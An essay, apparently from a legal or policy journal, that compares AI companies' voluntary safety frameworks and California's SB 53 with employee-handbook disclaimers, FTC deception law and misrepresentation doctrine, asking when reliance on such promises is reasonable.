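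SB 53's legal duty to comply seems to apply to documents that are less well known than Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its better-known *Preparedness Framework*, as the document that SB 53 requires. Someone who has heard of the law could easily but mistakenly conclude that it requires the companies to follow their voluntary policies.

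SB 53's rule on misleading statements covers what a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk in any document. A false description of current safeguards in a voluntary policy could therefore break the law, but an honest announcement that the company had changed its policy would not. This leaves AI companies with a freedom similar to that of most employers, who can end a handbook promise if they give reasonable notice. AI companies don't have to give advance notice, because they can publish the change and their reasons up to 30 days later.

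OpenAI's two documents also cover different risks. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The compliance document covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Even in the compliance document, OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and describes many of its thresholds for losing control of a model as exploratory. A framework can therefore remain imprecise even when a law requires the company to follow it.

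The history of OpenAI's rules on persuasion shows what a law can add. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion as one of the main risks in its *Preparedness Framework*, saying persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm. The previous version set a critical threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their natural interest. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's explanation unconvincing. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue or cover it in its rules on how people may use its models.

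OpenAI's May 2026 compliance document includes a related category, "harmful manipulation." The document also serves as a public summary of the company's safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. But OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. The code led OpenAI to address the subject again, but not to set a threshold as definite as the one it had dropped.

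### Reliance or distrust

Governments have used company promises both as a substitute for rules and as a model for them. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments obtained a pledge from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others to publish safety frameworks. The companies also pledged not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds they had set.

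Anthropic cited the Seoul pledge in its 2025 policy, shortly after promising not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has since dropped that promise, so it is debatable whether its policy still honors the pledge. The company can argue that the pledge let companies set their own thresholds and revise them. A government that had counted on the pledge to stop companies from building dangerous models would have little recourse, because the pledge, like the promise, was voluntary.

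Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for later laws (SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act). Karnofsky had hoped for this in 2023. He thought governments would find it easier to require a safeguard if many companies had adopted it voluntarily, and that strong political support might turn the companies' practices into a minimum standard.

Such laws show that legislators rely somewhat on AI companies' expertise but not much on their promises. California's legislators let each developer write its own framework, which makes sense if they thought developers understood the risks better than legislators did. But they also required developers to follow their frameworks and not mislead the public about them. They would have had less reason to add these duties if they had believed that the existing promises were already binding or that companies would always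 keep them.

The light requirements are weaker evidence of trust. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding California bill, in 2024, so legislators may have chosen transparency requirements for SB 53 because they thought those could pass. A legislator who delayed or abandoned a bill because a company had promised to pause would be clearer evidence of reliance. Enacted laws cannot provide that evidence, because they include only the bills that passed.

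Legislators also responded to the security incidents of summer 2026 by stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, reports these efforts and says that Meta had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in disclosing that its AI systems were involved in such incidents. OpenAI invoked its own framework to slow work on Astra that same week, but its voluntary promise had evidently not persuaded legislators that a law was unnecessary.

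## Whether a common misreading makes reliance reasonable

Legislators who doubt a company's promise can write a law, but most other people who rely on a promise and are harmed would have to convince a court that their reliance was reasonable. It would seem to help if most readers had understood the promise as they did, though how much it helps depends on the kind of claim.

### Three legal tests of a reader's belief

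| Area of law | Whose belief counts | Surveys of real readers | Effect of a clear hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee handbooks | A reasonable employee, as the judge or jury imagines her | Rare | Usually decides the case for the employer |
| Deceptive advertising | Reasonable consumers, including a significant minority of them | Accepted as evidence | Helps the advertiser only if readers notice and understand it |
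| Misrepresentation | The person who relied, given what she knew | Little use | Defeats the claim if it made the truth obvious to her |

In handbook cases, judges usually decide for themselves what a reasonable employee would have thought, and two cases that Pedersen compares show how much discretion this gives them. Kaiser, a health plan, gave its staff a manual that set out, in mandatory language, the steps to be taken before a dismissal. The manual's introduction read, "This manual is not a contract, but rather a statement of intention." Kaiser's director of public affairs claimed that it had fired her without following the steps. In 2000 the highest court of the District of Columbia held that a jury could find for her. The court thought the disclaimer was ambiguous because the sentence that denied a contract also stated what Kaiser intended to do.

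A year later, a Connecticut judge ruled against two nursing assistants who were fired after returning late from a break. The judge thought that, given the disclaimer alone, no reasonable jury could find a contract. That disclaimer was plainer than Kaiser's because it added that the company could end the job at any time, so the wording may explain part of the difference. But the judge never discussed what the rest of the handbook might have led the assistants to expect.

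Pedersen thinks Kim's surveys make the handbook test hard to apply. Courts treat a clear disclaimer as settling what a reasonable employee could expect, yet a clear disclaimer did not change the views of most of Kim's mistaken respondents. Pedersen suggests that courts may have to measure reasonable expectations by the average employee. But she warns that if they do this too loosely, employers and workers will find it nearly impossible to reach agreements.

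Advertising law already works somewhat as she suggests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something that matters to their choices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, misleading a significant minority of those consumers is enough. In a 1973 case about Firestone's advertisements for "The Safe Tire," a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of deception after a survey found that about 15% of people thought the company meant its tires were absolutely safe or free of defects. The FTC does not protect every reading, however, and says it would ignore, for example, the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

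The FTC can use surveys this way because it wants to know what an advertisement conveys, and real readers' answers are good evidence of that. Researchers usually add a control group to separate the effect of the advertisement from what people already believed. By that standard, Kim's results would give little help to a worker who sued over a handbook promise, because most of her respondents expected protection even without such a promise.

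Mistakes about the law cause a further difficulty, which came up in a trademark case between Pennsylvania State University and Vintage Brand, a company that sold goods with the university's old logos. The judge asked whether courts should correct, rather than perpetuate, a mistaken belief that such goods need the university's license. *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion?* (Beebe, Germano and Steckel, 2026) reports that he also asked whether the remedy should go no further than a disclaimer. If courts instead perpetuated the mistake, it would become true, because sellers would need permission once enough people believed they did. The same circularity would arise if a company's safety policy became binding because most people thought it was.

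A person who sues for misrepresentation must show that she was justified in relying on a false statement. In *Field v. Mans* (1995), the Supreme Court explained that the ordinary test in fraud cases takes account of the particular person's knowledge and experience. She need not have investigated, but she loses if a quick look would have exposed the falsehood. Other people's misreadings are weak evidence that her own reliance was justified. She must also show that the statement was false, and a promise counts as false here only if whoever made it did not intend to keep it. A company that promises to pause development, sincerely intends to do so, and later changes its mind has broken its promise without lying about its intentions.

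These tests give different weight to the number of people who share a misreading. The number matters a great deal if the dispute is about what the words conveyed, but much less if readers understood the words and only imagined the legal protection.

### Whether the law should yield to a shared mistake

A mistake that does not make reliance reasonable under present law might still be a reason to change the law. Kim offers two arguments for presuming that employers need just cause to fire someone. The first is that employers would have to announce at-will terms, whereas now they save on wages by keeping quiet. Workers can't easily raise the subject themselves. Kim, drawing on the law professor Samuel Issacharoff, points out that an applicant who asks about job security may sound like someone who plans to shirk.

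Her second argument is that people consent to a term by staying silent only if they know what their silence means. Kim would therefore follow the contract theorist Randy Barnett and set the default term to what the less informed side assumes. This argument holds even though many employers are confused about the law too. If both sides assume that the law requires a reason for dismissal, then that is the bargain they thought they were making.

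Issacharoff (2002), in *The Difficult Path from Observation to Prescription*, is sympathetic to changing the at-will default but doesn't think workers' mistakes can justify it. Evidence about how people behave does not settle what the law should do. A study can show that automatic enrollment gets more employees into a retirement plan, but not that they ought to save more. If the problem is that workers don't know the rule, he argues, the state could make employers post a notice about at-will employment, as they do about workers' compensation. He adds that employers also make mistakes, overestimating the legal risk of dismissing people and spending too much on precautions, yet nobody proposes a stronger at-will rule to correct this.

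The notice deserves more attention than he gives it. Workers had reason to discount Kim's disclaimer as an employer's bluster, but they couldn't discount a notice written by the state that way. In the experiments by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, information about the law changed many consumers' minds. Nobody seems to have tested whether such information changes workers' beliefs about dismissal.

Estlund would answer his comparison with misinformed employers by pointing out that employers gain from their workers' mistake. Workers who feel secure are more loyal and less interested in unions. Employers get this benefit without the legal duty that workers think comes with it, so they "have it both ways," as she puts it. The hearings that many of them hold over dismissals help sustain the mistaken belief. Lawyers distinguish the right to a hearing from the right to a good reason, but Estlund doubts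 that ordinary employees do. She admits she has no data on this. One test would be whether employees of large firms, which hold more hearings, are more often mistaken about the law.

Some judges share her objection. In *Ferguson v. Host International* (2001), a Massachusetts court noted that courts had become reluctant to let management "reap the benefits of a personnel manual" while avoiding its promises. The court dismissed the employer's disclaimers as the equivalent of fine print, even though they were at the front of the manual.

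The contrast between employers and employees is less sharp than Estlund's phrase suggests. Her own essay argues that many employees of large companies receive a rough kind of justice because their employers are too afraid of lawsuits. Those employees benefit from their employers' mistake, much as employers benefit from employees' mistakes. The stronger reason for treating the two differently is that employers write the documents and can pay a lawyer to correct their own errors.

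Estlund's remedy is a right to just cause that a worker can knowingly waive. In a demanding version, which draws on the federal rules for waiving age-discrimination claims, an employer might have to disclose its dismissals over the past five years, allow time to consult a lawyer and pay something for the waiver. In a lighter version, the worker would sign a statement that clearly describes the right and her waiver of it. The noncompete experiment by Cowgill and colleagues suggests that people would at least look at such a statement if it were on the first page.

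Estlund would let employers make the waiver a condition of the job, because an employer who wants everyone to sign has to tell everyone the truth, and may then find it worthwhile to offer something better than the bare at-will rule, such as quick arbitration. But employers would probably pass much of the cost on in lower wages, and many applicants could not afford to refuse. Estlund concedes that if only the two parties' interests counted, the benefits might not outweigh the drawbacks. She is persuaded by the effect on others, since an employee whom the company can fire for no reason is less likely to report a safety violation or refuse to break the law, whatever other rights that employee has on paper.

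She finds a precedent in rental law. Under the old rule, a tenant took an apartment as it was. In *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court held that city landlords owe their tenants a habitable home, whatever the lease says. The judges relied on what tenants expect, including heat, working plumbing and secure doors, but they cited no survey of tenants. They also pointed to the housing shortage, landlords' stronger bargaining position and the harm that bad housing does to the wider public. They used tenants' expectations to fit the duty into contract law, but imposed it because of these other concerns. Issacharoff's objection therefore seems right as far as it goes. A court should have some further reason before it turns a shared mistake into a right.

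According to Pedersen, Jesse Rudy accepted the evidence that workers misunderstand the at-will rule but still defended the rule in a 2002 article, *What They Don't Know Won't Hurt Them*. There is a serious case for the title's claim, since employers hardly ever fire people for no reason at all and workers are probably happier believing that the law protects them. Estlund, who sets out this case without accepting it, concedes that ignorance might be the best arrangement available. Kamiat (1996) thought Rock and Wachter's general point, that a fairness norm may work best without the courts, was powerful, but doubted, as Kim does, that workers had chosen such an arrangement.

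The mistake does hurt some people. Internal hearings are least likely to work when a manager has a bad reason for the dismissal, and employers at the bottom of the labor market may not fear a lawsuit enough to hold hearings at all. The mistake also harms a worker who leaves a secure job because she trusts the new employer's promise, even if most of her colleagues make the same mistake and never find out.

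Verkerke, who defended the at-will rule in 1995, has since criticized the idea that the law can inform people by making the other party put information in writing. In *Legal ignorance and information-forcing rules* (2015), he observes that contracts already contain an enormous amount of legal information, and that people have learned almost none of it because they don't read them. He thinks it would be wasteful to try to inform everyone fully. *Accommodating Legal Ignorance* supports him, pointing out that some ignorance is sensible because a person who wants to know her legal position has to predict how a court would apply a rule to her case, which takes a lawyer's skill.

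This weakens Kim's proposal more than Estlund's, since a default that employers can opt out of with a sentence in a handbook works only if workers read that sentence. It also shows that a mistake can be reasonable in one sense but not in another. A worker may be right not to spend a week studying employment law, but still have no good reason to give up another job because of what she assumes the law says.

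*Defusing Disclaimers* (Arnow-Richman and Verkerke 2026) proposes keeping the default and changing what a disclaimer can do. Arnow-Richman and Verkerke object that employers disclaim their own promises while keeping the terms that bind workers, such as noncompetes and arbitration agreements, fully enforceable. They argue that a court should treat the disclaimer as one source of terms among several, reconcile it with whatever else the employer promised, and interpret ambiguous language against the side that wrote it. The main advantage of their approach is that it doesn't require anyone to read more carefully.

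Employers would likely reply that no company could then be sure what it had agreed to, and that cautious ones would stop making promises. Courts often reason similarly. *The powerful role of unproven economic assumptions in work law*, from EPI, a think tank that favors stronger protection for workers, finds that judges let employers revoke job-security commitments because they assume that companies need flexibility and that enforcement would be ruinously expensive. It criticizes judges for accepting these assumptions without evidence. But a lack of evidence does not show that the assumptions are false, and employers might plausibly promise less. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much the promises were worth when employers could disclaim them.

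Another critic, Arnow-Richman, argues in *Just Notice* that all of these proposals focus on the wrong right. She argues that a just-cause rule helps only the few workers who can prove that their dismissal was purely arbitrary. She would require employers to give advance notice or severance pay. A worker with a few weeks' notice can look for another job even if she never understood the rule that allowed her employer to dismiss her.

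### Whether a few informed readers protect the rest

Defenders of the at-will rule can also answer that most workers don't need to understand it, as long as some do. In Schwartz and Wilde's model of shopping, a store that charges too much loses its careful customers to a rival. If there are enough careful customers, losing them outweighs the extra profit from everyone else, so the store charges the competitive price and careless shoppers benefit too. If there are too few, some stores earn more by giving them up, and prices spread upward toward the monopoly price.

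Kim explains that the model depends on conditions that may not hold. Sellers must find it too expensive to identify careful shoppers or to write separate contracts for them, and careful and careless shoppers must want roughly the same things.

Kim mainly answers that too few workers are informed for the model to work, but her article also contains a reason to doubt the condition about separate contracts. Employers sometimes promise just cause to a very few highly skilled employees, who are probably among the workers most likely to ask for it. An employer can therefore satisfy them without improving anyone else's terms.

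A small group of journalists, evaluators and analysts reads AI safety policies closely. Zinner compared versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing and noticed a deleted sentence. Williams and Freund followed the exception to Anthropic's promise to pause through several versions of its policy. Because of such readers, anyone can understand these documents far more easily than a worker can find out how an employer treats its staff.

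But Schwartz and Wilde's shoppers protect others by taking their money elsewhere, which a journalist who finds a loophole can't do. She can only embarrass the company or persuade customers, employees, investors or officials to act, and their interests may not match the public's. A business that buys access to a model mostly wants it to be capable, reliable and cheap, and an investor may gain from a weaker safety policy. Much of the danger from a catastrophe falls on people who are neither customers nor investors. Competition among AI companies would therefore supply less safety than the public would want, even if every customer read every framework.

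AI companies can also show informed readers material that they withhold from the public. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August report on the pace of its research, while the public got a redacted one. This makes METR's judgment more valuable, but other readers have to take some of it on trust. Specialists can also be wrong. Some people who follow AI safety closely missed a hedge and thought that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, so they could hardly have warned the public about the hedge.

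AI companies' researchers come closest to Schwartz and Wilde's careful shoppers. They are scarce and can join a rival, so a company that weakens its safety policy risks losing people it needs. Some critics said that people had made career decisions because of Anthropic's policy, which suggests that at least a few compared employers' safety policies. How far these researchers protect anyone else depends on whether they understood the hedges and still put safety first once they owned shares in the company.

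### How far the comparison with handbooks holds

AI safety frameworks most resemble employee handbooks in that the company alone chooses every word and decides whether a hedge goes in the first paragraph or in a footnote. The wording can also be similar. Kaiser called its manual a statement of intention and not a contract, and Anthropic describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals." The court in Kaiser's case thought that such a sentence could still lead an employee to expect the company to do as it said. But Kaiser's manual was full of mandatory steps, and the employee had worked under it for years.

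AI companies also benefit from trust, which may bring them customers and recruits. Estlund's complaint about employers applies to them to the extent that people wrongly believe the policy is binding. It applies less strongly to a company that states in the policy's first sentence that the policy is voluntary. AI companies also face greater consequences for changing their policies. An employer can usually depart from its handbook without outsiders noticing, but Anthropic was publicly criticized for weeks after it dropped its promise to pause.

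An AI company's conduct can reinforce its promises, as an employer's can. When OpenAI held back training runs in August 2026 because of a threshold in its own framework, it gave people a reason to take the framework seriously. They can reasonably predict that OpenAI will probably apply its thresholds again, but they would be mistaken to conclude that a court would make it do so.

The lack of a contract with the public matters because someone who never saw a framework will usually find it hard to show that she relied on it, unless she heard of the promise another way that the company had reason to expect. Consumer-protection law may reach further, because the FTC does not have to prove that any particular person relied on a statement. It has brought cases over privacy policies, which companies also write alone and few people read. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, the seller of the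 Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information, rented it out anyway, and then rewrote the policy to permit this. The FTC objected both to the broken promise and to the company's applying the new terms to information collected under the old ones.

A safety framework would be a harder case for the FTC. Gateway's customers had given it their information while the old promise was in effect, but most of the public gives an AI company nothing comparable. The FTC would also have to show that the safety promise mattered to consumers' choices, which would be easier if the company had used the promise to sell its product.

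The public may also start with different beliefs about AI companies' promises. Most of Kim's respondents assumed before reading anything that the law protected them, while Pew's survey found widespread distrust of AI companies. People who discount a promise do not rely on it much, though they may still believe that the law binds the company.

At-will disclaimers and AI hedges often differ in a way that affects which legal test fits best. An at-will disclaimer usually leaves the employer's promise unchanged but denies it legal force. The manual still describes the steps before a dismissal, but a worker cannot sue if the company skips them. Many AI hedges change the promise itself. When Anthropic says it will delay development only if it has a significant lead over its rivals, it makes no firm promise to delay when a rival is close behind. A reader who expects a delay anyway has misread the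 text or has not read as far as the condition.

Surveys of readers are therefore more useful for AI frameworks than they were for at-will disclaimers. Anthropic's 2025 policy opened with a commitment and put the exception in a footnote. The FTC generally holds that fine print does not cure a misleading headline. If many people who read only the opening expected Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors did, and people who saw the footnote beside it did not, it would be fair to blame the layout. Someone who had relied on the opening would then have a respectable argument that her reading was reasonable. That expectation is much harder to defend now that the policy puts its main hedge in the introduction.

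The right to amend a framework is closer to an at-will disclaimer, because it lets the company withdraw the promise altogether. Someone who reads that clause and assumes a regulator would forbid the change is making the same mistake as the workers. The company did not cause that mistake, however common it is, unless it encouraged people to make it. AI companies also have a better argument for this freedom than most employers do, since the tests and threats change from year to year. That is a reason to let them revise the policy, but not a reason to let them wait until afterward to tell the people who depend on it, as SB 53 allows.

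Estlund's waiver for workers would not transfer well to AI safety commitments, because nobody asks the public to sign anything before a company trains a model. Arnow-Richman's advance notice would work better, and a researcher deciding where to work or a customer choosing a supplier could use it. A standard statement at the top of every framework, worded by a regulator rather than the company, could list which parts the law requires and which the company may drop. The reasoning in the landlord case carries over best. If the judges were right that harm to outsiders justifies a duty the tenant never bargained for, the case for binding safety rules doesn't depend on how many people have misread a company's policy.

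Whether reliance is reasonable also depends on what the reader could have done instead. A recruit who asks a manager whether the policy is binding, and is told that it is, has done about as much as anyone could expect, and has a better claim than one who only read the website. A legislator has the weakest excuse, because her staff can find the footnote, she can question the company in public, and she can propose a bill to make the promise binding.
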